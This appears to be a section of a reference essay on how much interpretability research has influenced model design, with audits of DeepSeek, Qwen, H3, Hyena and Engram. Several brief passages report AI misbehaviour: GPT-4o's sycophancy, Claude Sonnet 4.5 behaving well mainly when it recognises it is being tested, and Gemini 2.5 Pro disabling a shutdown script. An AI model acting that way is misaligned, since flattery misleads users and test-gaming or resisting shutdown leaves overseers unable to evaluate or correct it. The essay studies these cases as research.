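Potts uses a narrower standard for interpretability when he turns to safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them. According to Potts, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found its causes through "free-form analysis", and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). He concludes that he still has no success story for interpretability in safety, because as far as the public knows nobody found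 a circuit or set of activations responsible for the problem. But he had counted free-form analysis as interpretability when he was discussing how to build better models. If he applied one standard to both, he would have to either count the GPT-4o fix as a success for interpretability or give up much of his broader reply.

Potts ends by advising the field to "book some more concrete wins when it comes to improving models". He evidently thinks the existing list of wins, which he says could be very long, has not persuaded enough people.

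### What Google DeepMind's interpretability team found useful

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, gave a less flattering account of its own work in late 2025. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* explains why the team stopped aiming for a near-complete understanding of how a network computes. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into a large set of components, only a few of them active at a time. It hoped each component would represent something recognisable. For months the team improved the measures of how accurately the components reproduced the original activations, without learning whether the method was useful.

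The team learned more by trying sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler techniques such as probes and steering vectors did better. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Even so, the team decided that the method did not justify the effort the field was putting into it.

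The team's main example of success comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8 per cent of cases. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda (2025) stresses that the method was crude. The vector was the difference between the activations for a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user. Nanda adds that the more ambitious programme of reverse engineering had contributed nothing to the method.

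Anthropic used a commercial model's internals for a practical purpose before release, which citation data would be unlikely to reveal. This changed how the company tested a model it had already trained, but neither the post nor the talk mentions any resulting change to the model's training or design.

The same reservation applies to the team's work on Google's own models. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down mid-task. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority. After that it always complied, and they never needed to examine its activations. Nanda also says that his team has been reading transcripts from the reinforcement learning stage of Gemini 3's training, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.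 He reports finding strange behaviour there but does not say whether anyone changed the training as a result. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind therefore have access to a flagship model's training records, and at least some of their work with those records consists of careful reading.

The team was not trying to improve pretraining or architecture, so this evidence does not show that interpretability is useless for either. The team chooses problems by asking what would help artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work, to "go well". The post mentions designing new architectures only as an example of research with slow feedback.

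The team's advice might even be wrong for anyone who wants to influence engineering. The team discourages most work on toy models and very small language models because their quirks may not carry over to larger ones. But Anthropic's researchers first described induction heads, which are among Potts's best examples, in such models. One commenter on the post objected that important discoveries mostly come from open-ended curiosity. The team concedes that this may be true, but thinks the field already has plenty of curiosity-driven work.

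The successes these researchers report mostly rely on simple tools. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda describes himself as a convert to probes, a "really boring technique" that works. Simple tools make the field's influence harder to measure, because the evidence looks the same whether an engineer thought of one independently or got it from a paper.

Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire describe work closer to model engineering in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. They present a way to reduce hallucinations, a model's confident false statements, by training the model with reinforcement learning that uses probes of its internals. The episode's notes call the method a proof of concept and do not report that any widely used model depends on it. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive,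 Eric Ho, argues that interpretability will be critical as AI systems take on more important tasks, though his company depends on that forecast coming true.

### Memory, credit and the meaning of "helped"

Nearly all of these accounts come from people with an interest in the answer. Potts was defending a field he names among his favourites. Nanda was criticising his own team's work, which makes the criticism more believable, but he was also recommending a new programme that looks better if the old one failed.

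People can give interpretability too little credit because they forget where they learned an idea as readily as they stop citing it. They can also give it too much credit by misremembering why they adopted a technique. For example, an engineer might adopt a normalisation trick because it stops a training run from failing, then read a year later that the trick suppresses outlier features. Five years on, she may sincerely remember that explanation as her reason.

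Even when engineers remember accurately, their reports that interpretability "helped" may not show how much it contributed. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that a test of an interpretability method means little until someone has specified the decision, the information available, how the outcome is scored and the best achievable result. Her examples are about people who audit models, but the point applies to engineers too. Suppose a team has to choose between two designs, and a small training run picks the better one 95 per cent of the time. Looking at activations can then raise the success rate by at most five percentage points. If small runs were no better than a coin toss, because the designs behave differently at full size, looking at activations could help much more. An engineer might report that interpretability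 "helped" in either case.

### Use that nobody publishes

Developers have good reason to publish safety problems they find by looking inside their models, since this reassures customers and regulators, but they have a commercial reason to keep quiet about cheaper ways to train. Safety work should therefore be overrepresented in the laboratories' public accounts of interpretability. The best-documented examples concern testing and monitoring, but we can infer little from this about how often interpretability improves pretraining.

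Public accounts, like citation graphs, tend to leave out failed attempts. The disappointing sparse autoencoder result is public partly because Google DeepMind's team was willing to publish it and partly because a better autoencoder would have had no obvious commercial value. Interpretability staff may also not know whether their findings are used, because a pretraining engineer at the same company can act on an internal note without telling them.

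Any estimate of the unpublished use of interpretability findings is a guess, but secrecy probably hides the reasons for a design more thoroughly than the design itself. When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can inspect the architecture, but not the alternatives the company rejected or why it rejected them. Details of the training procedure are easier to hide than the architecture.

Not counting the one practitioner in 2024, the two surveys reached 33 people in industry research or practice who might have known about such use, and there is no sign that many of them worked on pretraining. A short anonymous survey of a few dozen pretraining and architecture engineers would be more informative than another 138 answers from the general NLP community. The questions could cover when the engineers last changed a model because of something they saw in its activations, where they got the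 idea to look, and what they would have done otherwise.

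## The reasons given in technical reports of deployed models

Developers who release a model's weights usually publish a technical report, and many of these reports give a sentence or two on why each part of the design is there. These sentences are stated motivations, so they can place a component at grade 3 but not grade 4. They are still better evidence than most survey answers, because their writers had just built the model.

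Auditing a technical report means listing the model's main design components, finding the reason the developers give for each, tracing any credit to earlier work back one step, and grading the influence of interpretability findings. The grades below are this reference's judgements, and another reader might well change a few. For most components, they rest on how the developers describe the work they cite, so they would miss a finding further back in the chain of citations.

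The method misses a good deal because reports often give no reason for a component, particularly one the developer has used for years. Grade 0 therefore means only that the stated reasons show no link to interpretability research. Closed models are a larger gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long documents about what their leading models can do and how they tested them, but almost nothing about architecture. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also employ some of the best-known interpretability teams, so the audit cannot assess the companies where interpretability seems most likely to have influenced design.

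### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) is DeepSeek's report on a model it released in September 2026. The model accepts text and images, handles up to a million tokens at once, and has 552 billion parameters in its transformer and another 196 billion in lookup tables. The report's subtitle is "Pushing the Limits of KV Cache Compression", and most of the model's design serves that aim.

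A KV cache stores the keys and values a model has computed for earlier text, so that the model does not have to recompute them for each new token. AI agents, which call tools and read long outputs over many turns, make this cache very large. It fills the processor's fast memory, and between turns the operator has to store it on disk or in ordinary memory and then load it back. DeepSeek's engineers call these memory and transfer demands, together with the computation spent on reading prompts, the main obstacle to cheaper deployment.

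The reported cache size for the full context, 890 bytes per token, follows from the configuration. Only four of the 40 layers compute keys and values for the full context; the others reuse them or attend only to recent text. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 numbers at four bits (256 bytes), a search key of 128 numbers at four bits (64 bytes), and 36 bytes of scaling factors. That is 356 bytes per entry, or 890 bytes per token. At a million tokens the cache needs about 0.9 gigabytes, roughly a quarter of what the predecessor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, needed.

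The causal encoder-decoder cuts the work of reading a prompt. In an ordinary transformer each layer computes keys and values from its own input, so the whole prompt has to pass through every layer. V4.1-Flash computes the full-context keys and values of its upper 20 layers directly from the output of layer 20,

$$C_l = H_{L/2}\,W_l^{KV}, \qquad l > L/2,$$

where $H_{L/2}$ is that output, $L$ is the number of layers and $W_l^{KV}$ is a learned matrix for layer $l$. Most of the prompt can then skip the upper half, which nearly halves the computation. DeepSeek credits the inspiration to YOCO, a 2024 design in which the upper layers share the cache of the lower ones.

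In Compressed Sparse Attention 2, each position attends to the 128 most recent tokens and to 512 entries that a small scoring module selects from the full-context cache. Some layers reuse another layer's cache, and some also reuse its selection. DeepSeek again gives storage and computation as its reasons, and cites earlier work that shared caches or selections between layers.

The next component, Single-Pass mHC (manifold-constrained hyper-connections), concerns the residual stream. V4.1-Flash carries four parallel streams, and each block mixes them using coefficients predicted from their contents. In DeepSeek's earlier version, each block predicted its own coefficients, which required several passes over memory. Now each block uses the coefficients that the previous block predicted, so a single pass is enough. For $n$ streams of width $d$, memory traffic per block falls from $(4n+4)d$ values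 to $(2n+2)d$, or from $20d$ to $10d$ with four streams. The engineers report a negligible loss of quality.

DSpark speeds up text generation. A small network drafts five tokens, and the large model checks as many of them as seem worthwhile under the current load. Storing the main cache in four bits instead of eight nearly halves its size. For a related part of the cache, the engineers chose a standard four-bit format so that the model would run on as many kinds of hardware as possible, although other formats were more accurate in their tests.

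DeepSeek trains most of the weight matrices with Muon, an optimizer that computes each update from the whole matrix. It applies Muon to each attention head separately, because heads differ, and reports that this works better. It trains the lookup tables with a different method because Adam, an older and very common optimizer, would have needed far more memory.

Each mixture-of-experts layer has 384 specialised feed-forward blocks, of which a token uses six, and one block that all tokens share. DeepSeek keeps this design from its earlier models without arguing for it again. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the usual reason for it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, which is that a model can be made much larger without a proportional increase in computation.

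### Does anything besides Engram lead back to interpretability?

Engram is V4.1-Flash's n-gram embedding module, which contains the lookup tables. In the V4.1-Flash report, DeepSeek explains it in half a sentence as a way to separate memorisation from computation. In earlier work, Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers use up several early layers to recognise a name that spans several tokens, citing Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) and Jin and colleagues (2025). That puts Engram at grade 3.

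Cheng and colleagues also give reasons unrelated to interpretability. Old n-gram models capture fixed phrases with little computation, and the tables can be stored in ordinary memory because the tokens alone determine which rows the model will need. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek removed a small component of the original module because the gain did not justify the extra complexity in serving, and it put the two sets of tables at the second and fifteenth layers to balance memory use during training.

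Among the other components, bounded replay comes closest to being justified by an interpretability finding. It avoids storing the cache for the sliding window, which took up nearly half of the stored total in the previous generation although it was useful for only a few minutes. Each layer looks back 128 tokens, so information could in principle travel another 128 tokens with every layer, and rebuilding the cache exactly would require the upper 20 layers to reprocess 2,560 tokens. DeepSeek reprocesses only the last 128. Its engineers write that they based this choice on earlier work showing that information travels a much shorter distance in practice.

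That earlier work is a 2025 paper on PowerAttention, a sparse-attention design. Bounded replay gets grade 3 if the paper's researchers measured the distance inside trained networks, which would make the result an interpretability finding, and grade 0 if they inferred it from scores on long texts.

The engineers who built the four-bit cache looked at activations but drew on no interpretability paper. They wanted to leave out one of the format's two scaling factors. They calculated that normalisation keeps every value below about 22.6, saw a maximum of about 10 during training, and noted that their format can represent values up to 2,688. These checks ruled out outlier features, the usual danger in low-bit storage.

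Two more reasons refer to differences inside the network. DeepSeek balances the load on the experts separately for images and text. It says their tokens have different representations and may prefer different experts, but offers no measurement or citation for this. To support using Muon on separate heads, it cites Zhang and colleagues (2024), who studied transformers through the curvature of the training loss. Mosbach and colleagues' broad category of interpretability and analysis, which covers training dynamics, would include that paper, but the narrower definition does not.

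| Component | Printed reason | Does the reason refer to internals? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal encoder-decoder | less computation on prompts | no | 0 |
| Compressed Sparse Attention 2 | smaller cache, less searching | no | 0 |
| Bounded replay | no need to store the local cache or rebuild it exactly | yes | 0 or 3 |
| Single-Pass mHC | half the memory traffic | no | 0 |
| Engram | memorisation separate from computation | yes, one step back | 3 |
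| DSpark | faster writing | no | 0 |
| Four-bit main cache | less storage | yes, the team's own measurement | 0 |
| Optimizer | differences between heads; less memory | no, training behaviour only | 0 |
| Mixture-of-experts | none for the design itself | yes, for balancing images and text | 0 |
| SwiGLU feed-forward units | none | no | 0 |

One component in ten clearly goes back to published interpretability research, and at most two do. Knowledge of internals plays some part in four.

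This count treats all components as equally important, which they are not. Engram's tables hold about a quarter of the model's parameters. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set the tables to zero in the released model and tested it on PopQA, a benchmark of questions about little-known people and works. Accuracy fell by 36.8 points from about 52, and the model still wrote well-formed answers, but often with the wrong facts. The drop overstates what Engram adds, because the rest of the network could have learned some of these facts if it had been trained without the tables. Even so, the one component with a clear interpretability premise is also one of the most important for the model's factual recall.

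### Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

The Qwen team at Alibaba explains its choices at greater length in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, of which it uses six billion per token, and n-gram tables with another 51 billion. The team reports that the model beats a 397-billion-parameter predecessor on eight of 14 benchmarks with about a ninth of the training computation.

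The model's developers give reasons for some components but not others. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the released configuration has 48 layers with 512 experts each, plus a layer that drafts tokens. The design report gives no reason for using mixture-of-experts and discusses drafting only as something that sparse attention must not disturb.

| Component | Printed reason | Grade |
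|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers | cost of attention on long texts | 0 |
| Qwen Sparse Attention | cost of searching long texts | 0 |
| Gated Residual | more capacity, stable training | 2, perhaps 3 |
| N-gram tables | capacity at almost no extra computation | 0, but 3 one step back |
| Muon optimizer | effective at scale | 0 |
| Mixture-of-experts | none | 0 |
| Drafting layer | none | 0 |
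| SwiGLU feed-forward units | none | 0 |

Gated DeltaNet replaces attention with a fixed-size summary of the text, which the model updates at every token. The Qwen team keeps full attention in every fourth layer because exact retrieval from a long text is hardly possible with a fixed-size summary. This argument is about what each mechanism can do in principle, so it requires no knowledge of a trained network.

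The Gated Residual is hard to classify. Like DeepSeek's model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has four residual streams. Learned gates multiply each number in the streams by a factor between zero and one before a block reads them. The team took the gate from its own earlier work, where it had made training more stable. According to the team, a network needs some way to rescale its activations, and without a gate it does so by producing a few enormous outliers, which make training fragile.

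The team tested this with two training runs that differed only in the gate, both at three times the best learning rate. With the gate, sudden jumps in the loss fell from 32.0 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps, and the outliers shrank. The team's stated reason for adopting the gate is stability, and the report later describes the effect on outliers as the mechanism, so grade 2 seems right. The earlier work, including a study of gated attention and attention sinks, might justify grade 3.

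The n-gram tables are partly based on Engram. The Qwen team credits the tables' gate to Cheng and colleagues but also cites several other papers on n-gram embeddings, some from 2021 and 2022. The team gives capacity and cost as its reasons and does not mention early layers that waste computation on names.

The team's tests cast some doubt on that premise. If the tables help by sparing the early layers some work, they should help much less when they come late. The team tried seven positions, with the same number of table parameters each time. The average score on nine benchmarks was 45.4 without tables, 47.9 with tables at layer 2 and 47.4 with tables at layer 25. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, had found that early placement works better. The Qwen team's test is not decisive, since a late lookup can still supply a missing fact. The team chose layer 2 because the system can fetch the rows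 from ordinary memory while layer 1 is computing.

The team also tried replacing experts with tables while keeping the total size constant. The loss was lowest when the tables held a quarter of the parameters, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues, but benchmark scores did not clearly improve. The team therefore added the tables in addition to the experts, which took up storage but needed almost no extra computation.

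The Qwen engineers examined their network as an interpretability researcher would, by splitting each block's input into contributions from earlier blocks. In a 20-layer test model, one stream carried information across many layers while the other three stayed local. The first layer contributed 13.8 per cent of the input to layer 15's attention module, compared with 2.0 per cent in a matching model with an ordinary residual stream. The engineers note that this agrees with earlier observations, including those of Elhage and colleagues in Anthropic's 2021 account of the residual stream. They did this analysis after building the Gated Residual, so it is a post hoc explanation of the design.

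The engineers did base one design on what they saw inside trained models. Two of the four streams usually dominated, so, to move less data, they let each block read only the two streams with the highest gate values. Loss and benchmark scores hardly changed during pretraining, but quality fell clearly after the later stages of training, and the team dropped the idea.

### One component in 18, or four

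Of the 18 components across the two reports, only DeepSeek's Engram is clearly based on a published interpretability finding. A generous count adds bounded replay, the Gated Residual and Qwen's n-gram tables, for a total of four. Nearly all the other reasons given concern memory, bandwidth, computation or stability.

The share depends on how components are counted. Compressed Sparse Attention 2 combines several ways of saving computation, and listing them separately would lower the share. Leaving out the components for which neither team gives a reason would raise it. The sample is also small and skewed, since both models come from Chinese developers that publish unusually detailed reports, and both use sparse attention, four residual streams, n-gram tables and the Muon optimizer. Engram is the only module in the firm count, so without it the answer would change from "rarely" to "never".

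### Gated linear units and choice by trial

SwiGLU, which appears in both tables without a reason, is the best-known example of a component that engineers adopted because it worked. In symbols, a standard feed-forward block has an input $x$, two matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and a nonlinear function $\phi$. A gated linear unit adds a third matrix $V$:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x), \qquad \mathrm{GLU}(x) = W_2\,\big(\phi(W_1 x)\odot Vx\big).$$

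The symbol $\odot$ means that the two vectors are multiplied element by element, so one controls how much of the other passes through. In SwiGLU, $\phi(z)$ is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$. Noam Shazeer, then at Google, tried several such units in transformers in 2020 and found that they improved results. He offered no explanation and jokingly attributed their success to divine benevolence.

Six years later, neither the DeepSeek nor the Qwen engineers offer an explanation. DeepSeek lists SwiGLU among its settings. The Qwen team discusses it only because the training software stores two of its matrices as one, which interferes with the Muon optimizer. A plausible explanation is that multiplication lets the block combine two features directly, whereas an ordinary block has to approximate the combination. But nothing in either report suggests that this idea guided the choice, so it reaches grade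 2 at most.

Qwen's explanation of gates as a means of rescaling may not apply to SwiGLU either, because the team tested that explanation on a different gate. SwiGLU may even add to the problem of large activations. DeepSeek caps SwiGLU's values at 10, following gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The Qwen team treats such caps as a way to control activations and says its own gates make them unnecessary.

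Developers have chosen model designs by trial more systematically since 2020. To design the Gated Residual, the Qwen team trained a series of models with 25 billion parameters and kept each addition only if it improved results enough to justify including it. The average score on nine benchmarks was 50.9 with an ordinary residual stream, 52.5 with four streams and fixed mixing weights, 54.5 when the weights depended on the data, and 54.7 for the final design. Similar comparisons led the team to prefer sigmoid gates to the alternatives and to discard an operation that mixed the streams with one another, and none of these choices required a theory of why it helped.

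Trial and error works less well when quick tests mislead. The restriction to two streams looked harmless until the later stages of training. Removing positional encodings from the full-attention layers also made little difference in pretraining, but after the later stages the model was much more likely to keep writing without stopping. Hullman's argument about the value of information implies that knowing a network's internals could help engineers most in these cases. The Qwen team instead names the speed of evaluation as its main bottleneck and wants a quicker medium-sized test that predicts how designs will rank after the later stages of training.

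## Cases in which the interpretability finding came first

DeepSeek's Engram is the only component of the two audited models whose designers clearly started from a published interpretability finding. The designs of H3 and Hyena, replacements for attention from 2022 and 2023, just as clearly started from published findings. Each finding appeared before the design, so the dates allow for counterfactual influence (grade 4). It is harder to tell whether engineers would soon have built much the same thing without the finding.

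### H3 and the recall tests

Attention is expensive on long texts because each position compares itself with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. A state space model (SSM) avoids these comparisons. It keeps a state, a vector of fixed size, and updates it at each position $i$:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i.$$

Here $u_i$ is the input, $x_i$ the state and $y_i$ the output, and training sets the four matrices. The amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. By 2022 SSMs were among the best models for audio and time series, but they did worse than transformers on language.

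In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues tried to find out which abilities state space models (SSMs) lacked. They drew on the induction head research of Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, who had argued that the ability to solve simple recall tasks accounts for most of a transformer's in-context learning. Fu and Dao's team trained small two-layer models on two such tasks. In the induction head task, a 30-symbol sequence contains a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to give the symbol that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the sequence consists of keys and values, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", and the model has to give the value paired with the last key, here 2.

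| Layer type | Accuracy on the induction head task (%) | Accuracy on associative recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS) were existing SSM layers, and GSS hardly beat guessing on the induction head task. The team concluded that these layers lacked two abilities, storing a token that comes after a particular event and comparing tokens at different positions. Their new layer, H3, has parts for both:

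$$\mathrm{H3}(Q,K,V) = Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big).$$

The layer computes queries, keys and values from its input, as attention does. The shift SSM moves the keys along by one position, so at each position the layer has the previous token's key. The diagonal SSM can hold information for the rest of the sequence, for example by keeping a running total.

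In the earlier example, "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", suppose a head's keys and queries are zero except at the letter "a". At "2", the shifted key is nonzero because the previous token was "a", so the head adds the value "2" to its running total. At the other numbers the shifted key is zero, so the head adds nothing. At the final "a" the query is nonzero, so the head outputs the stored "2". With one head for each key, a single H3 layer can solve the whole task, and Fu and colleagues show how to set its weights by hand.

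This closely resembles an induction head. The shift SSM plays the role of the attention head that records the previous token, and an appendix to the H3 paper notes that this head approximates the same shift. The interpretability finding therefore seems to have contributed part of H3's mechanism as well as the tests. The multiplications come from linear attention, which the paper describes as a loose inspiration for H3. Linear attention takes less computation than standard attention because it replaces the softmax and can then use running sums instead of pairwise comparisons.

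Fu and colleagues explicitly credit Olsson and colleagues with inspiring their tasks, and write that explorations of how transformers work "have informed the design of H3", which places the case at grade 3.

### What the recall ability was worth in language

The team then trained models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. They also tried hybrids that kept attention in two of the twelve layers.

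| Layer type | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer (all attention) | n/a | 20.6 |

In models without attention, H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between GSS and the transformer, which is good evidence that the missing abilities mattered. In the hybrids, H3 beat GSS by only 0.2 points. GSS had nearly failed the induction head task, so the two attention layers apparently supplied most of what it lacked. An engineer who kept a little attention could have skipped the interpretability-inspired layer and lost almost nothing. Fu and colleagues also note that the designers of GSS had already combined their layer with attention earlier in 2022.

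The recall tests did not reliably predict language performance either. S4D beat GSS on both tasks but had worse perplexity. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding benchmarks, a pure H3 model averaged 40.4 per cent without examples, compared with 50.8 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. It did worst on the two reading tests, scoring 4.6 and 15.8 per cent where GPT-Neo scored 59.9 and 39.6. Near-perfect recall over 20 symbols had evidently not given the pure model what it needed to answer questions about a passage. The hybrid averaged 53.9 per cent across the benchmarks.

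At 2.7 billion parameters, the hybrid outperformed a GPT-Neo of the same size on the Pile, a large public collection of text, with a perplexity of 5.4 against 5.7. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated 1,240 tokens a second from 1,536-token prompts, compared with 520 for a transformer. Part of the paper's practical value comes from FlashConv, a faster way to compute SSMs on graphics processors, which did not draw on interpretability.

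### Hyena

Three members of the H3 team also worked on its successor, *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). Poli, Massaroli and colleagues wanted a layer that could match transformers without attention. They cite Olsson and colleagues and H3 as evidence that attention uses only a small part of its capacity for comparing tokens. They describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability".

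Hyena alternates two cheap operations. One is a long convolution, in which each output is a weighted sum of earlier inputs and the weights depend only on how far back each input lies. The other multiplies the result, number by number, by a vector that the layer computes from the text:

$$z^1_t = v_t, \qquad z^{n+1}_t = x^n_t\,(h^n * z^n)_t, \qquad y_t = z^{N+1}_t.$$

The vectors $v$ and $x^n$ come from the input, $h^n$ is a learned filter, the star stands for convolution, and $N$ is the number of rounds. A small network generates each filter, so a filter can be as long as the text without needing more parameters. H3 is the case with two rounds, and GSS is the case with one.

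The team drew three properties of attention from its tests. What an attention layer does depends on the input, its number of parameters does not grow with the length of the text, and it can reach any earlier position. All three can be seen in the formula for attention, without examining a trained model. Fast algorithms for multiplying structured matrices suggested the step from two rounds to any number. Interpretability research mainly contributed a set of tests and a reason to take them seriously. Hyena gets grade 3 for its stated premise, though that premise shaped less of its design than it did in H3.

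The team made the tests much harder. On associative recall with sequences of 131,000 tokens, a two-layer Hyena answered 97.2 per cent correctly and H3 answered 0.6 per cent. A transformer did not fit in memory at that length, and at 30,000 tokens it answered 32.4 per cent correctly. Attention can in principle solve this task at any length, so the transformer's low score was probably due more to difficulty in training than to a limit on what it could compute.

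On the Pile, with 355 million parameters and 15 billion tokens of training, Hyena reached a perplexity of 9.2 and a transformer 9.1. Hyena needed about 18 per cent fewer operations, which Poli and colleagues round to 20. For the smaller pair of models, the counts were almost the same. Hyena also uses the hardware less efficiently, so even with fewer operations it ran faster than a well-optimised attention layer only on texts longer than somewhere between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

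### What survives of H3 and Hyena

Neither of the 2026 models in the audit contains an H3 or Hyena layer. DeepSeek kept attention and made it sparse. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is closer to the H3 hybrid, since it keeps full attention in every fourth layer and the H3 hybrid kept it in every sixth. The Qwen team did this because Gated DeltaNet is weak at exact retrieval, which resembles the diagnosis in the H3 paper. But that argument does not depend on examining a trained network, and the GSS team was building hybrids before H3 existed. The hybrid layout has outlasted the H3 layer, but it is the part of the H3 work that draws least on induction heads.

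Mamba may also have drawn on an interpretability finding. Tri Dao, one of the two lead authors of the H3 paper, later designed Mamba with Albert Gu, whom the H3 paper thanks for discussing its architecture. This makes it plausible that induction heads influenced Mamba, as Orgad and colleagues claim, but shared authorship does not show why the designers made any particular choice.

The tests have stayed in use longer than the layers. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) uses small tasks, including a version of associative recall with many questions per sequence, to guide the design of new models. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) also uses associative recall, and compares architectures by intervening on their internals, which earlier comparisons on such tasks had not done.

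Engineers could have found these tests without Anthropic's work, though. *Zoology* (2023) traces associative recall to research on memory in the late 1960s and the 1980s, and notes that developers of recurrent networks were using a very similar synthetic test from 2014. Fu and colleagues credit the task to a 2016 paper on recurrent networks, where an SSM designer in 2022 could have found it.

That designer would have lacked evidence that recall matters for language. The work on induction heads supplied an argument that it does, and also seems to have supplied the more revealing test. GSS scored 78 per cent on the older task, which might have looked like a minor weakness, but 6.8 per cent on the task named after induction heads. So the finding probably did bring H3 forward, perhaps by several months. But neither of the models audited here contains the H3 layer, so this is not evidence that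 the finding affected models in wide use.

### Engram's premise

The finding behind Engram concerns names that span several tokens. In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues published Patchscopes, a method in which researchers insert the vector a model has computed at some layer into a separate run whose prompt asks for a description, then read what the model writes. Cheng and colleagues, who designed Engram, reproduce one of the Patchscopes results. The table gives the descriptions that came from the vector at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales".

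| Layer | What the model wrote | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | a country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | a country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | a title of female sovereigns or queens consort | some Princess of Wales |
| 5 | a title of the wife of the Prince of Wales | some Princess of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles | Diana |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model rebuilds a fixed table entry each time the name appears, and that this wastes layers that could do harder reasoning. The example shows that the name takes six layers to resolve, but not that those layers did no other work at the same time. The idea that an explicit table would free up capacity was therefore a testable hypothesis.

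### The lookup and the gate

Engram first merges tokens that differ only in trivial ways, such as "Apple" with and without a leading space or a capital letter. This shrinks the vocabulary by 23 per cent. At each position $t$ it then takes the phrases $g_{t,n}$ formed by the last $n$ tokens, where $n$ is 2 or 3 in the research version. There are far too many possible phrases to give each one its own row in a table, so a hash function $\varphi$ turns the phrase into a row number, and Engram reads that row of a table $\mathbf{E}$:

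$$\mathbf{e}_{t,n,k} = \mathbf{E}_{n,k}\big[\varphi_{n,k}(g_{t,n})\big].$$

Two unrelated phrases sometimes map to the same row. Engram therefore looks up each phrase in eight tables, indexed by $k$, each with a different hash function. Two phrases that collide in one table will probably not collide in the others. Engram then joins all the retrieved rows into one vector $\mathbf{e}_t$.

That vector is the same wherever the phrase occurs, so a gate decides how much of it to use. Engram multiplies the retrieved vector by one learned matrix, $\mathbf{W}_K$, to get a key, and by another to get a value. It then compares the key with the model's current vector $\mathbf{h}_t$:

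$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}_t)\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{W}_K\mathbf{e}_t)\,/\,\sqrt{d}\right).$$

RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, $d$ is the vector's dimension, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ gives a number between zero and one. $\alpha_t$ is large when the retrieved entry suits the context and falls towards zero when the entry comes from a collision or the wrong sense of a word. The module multiplies the value by $\alpha_t$, passes the result through a short convolution and adds the output to the residual stream.

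If each word is one token, the longest phrase the research version can look up at "Wales" is "Princess of Wales", which supplies about as much information as the ordinary model has by layer 4 or 5. The short convolution can add the row that Engram retrieved three tokens earlier, at the comma after "Diana". DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has no such convolution, and its longest phrase, four tokens, reaches back only to the comma. The deployed module can therefore replace most of the steps in the motivating example, but attention still has to connect the title with the woman.

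### The gain at equal size

To test the design fairly, Cheng and colleagues moved parameters from the experts of a mixture-of-experts model into the tables while keeping the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed. In models of about ten billion parameters, the loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 with about a fifth of the inactive parameters in the tables, lowering perplexity by about 1.4 per cent. Moving many more parameters raised the loss again, because the tables cannot do the experts' reasoning.

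They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens, all with 3.8 billion parameters active per token.

| Measure | Experts only, 27B | With tables, 27B | Larger tables, 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile | 1.960 | 1.950 | 1.942 |
| MMLU (exam questions, %) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles, %) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| TriviaQA (facts, %) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
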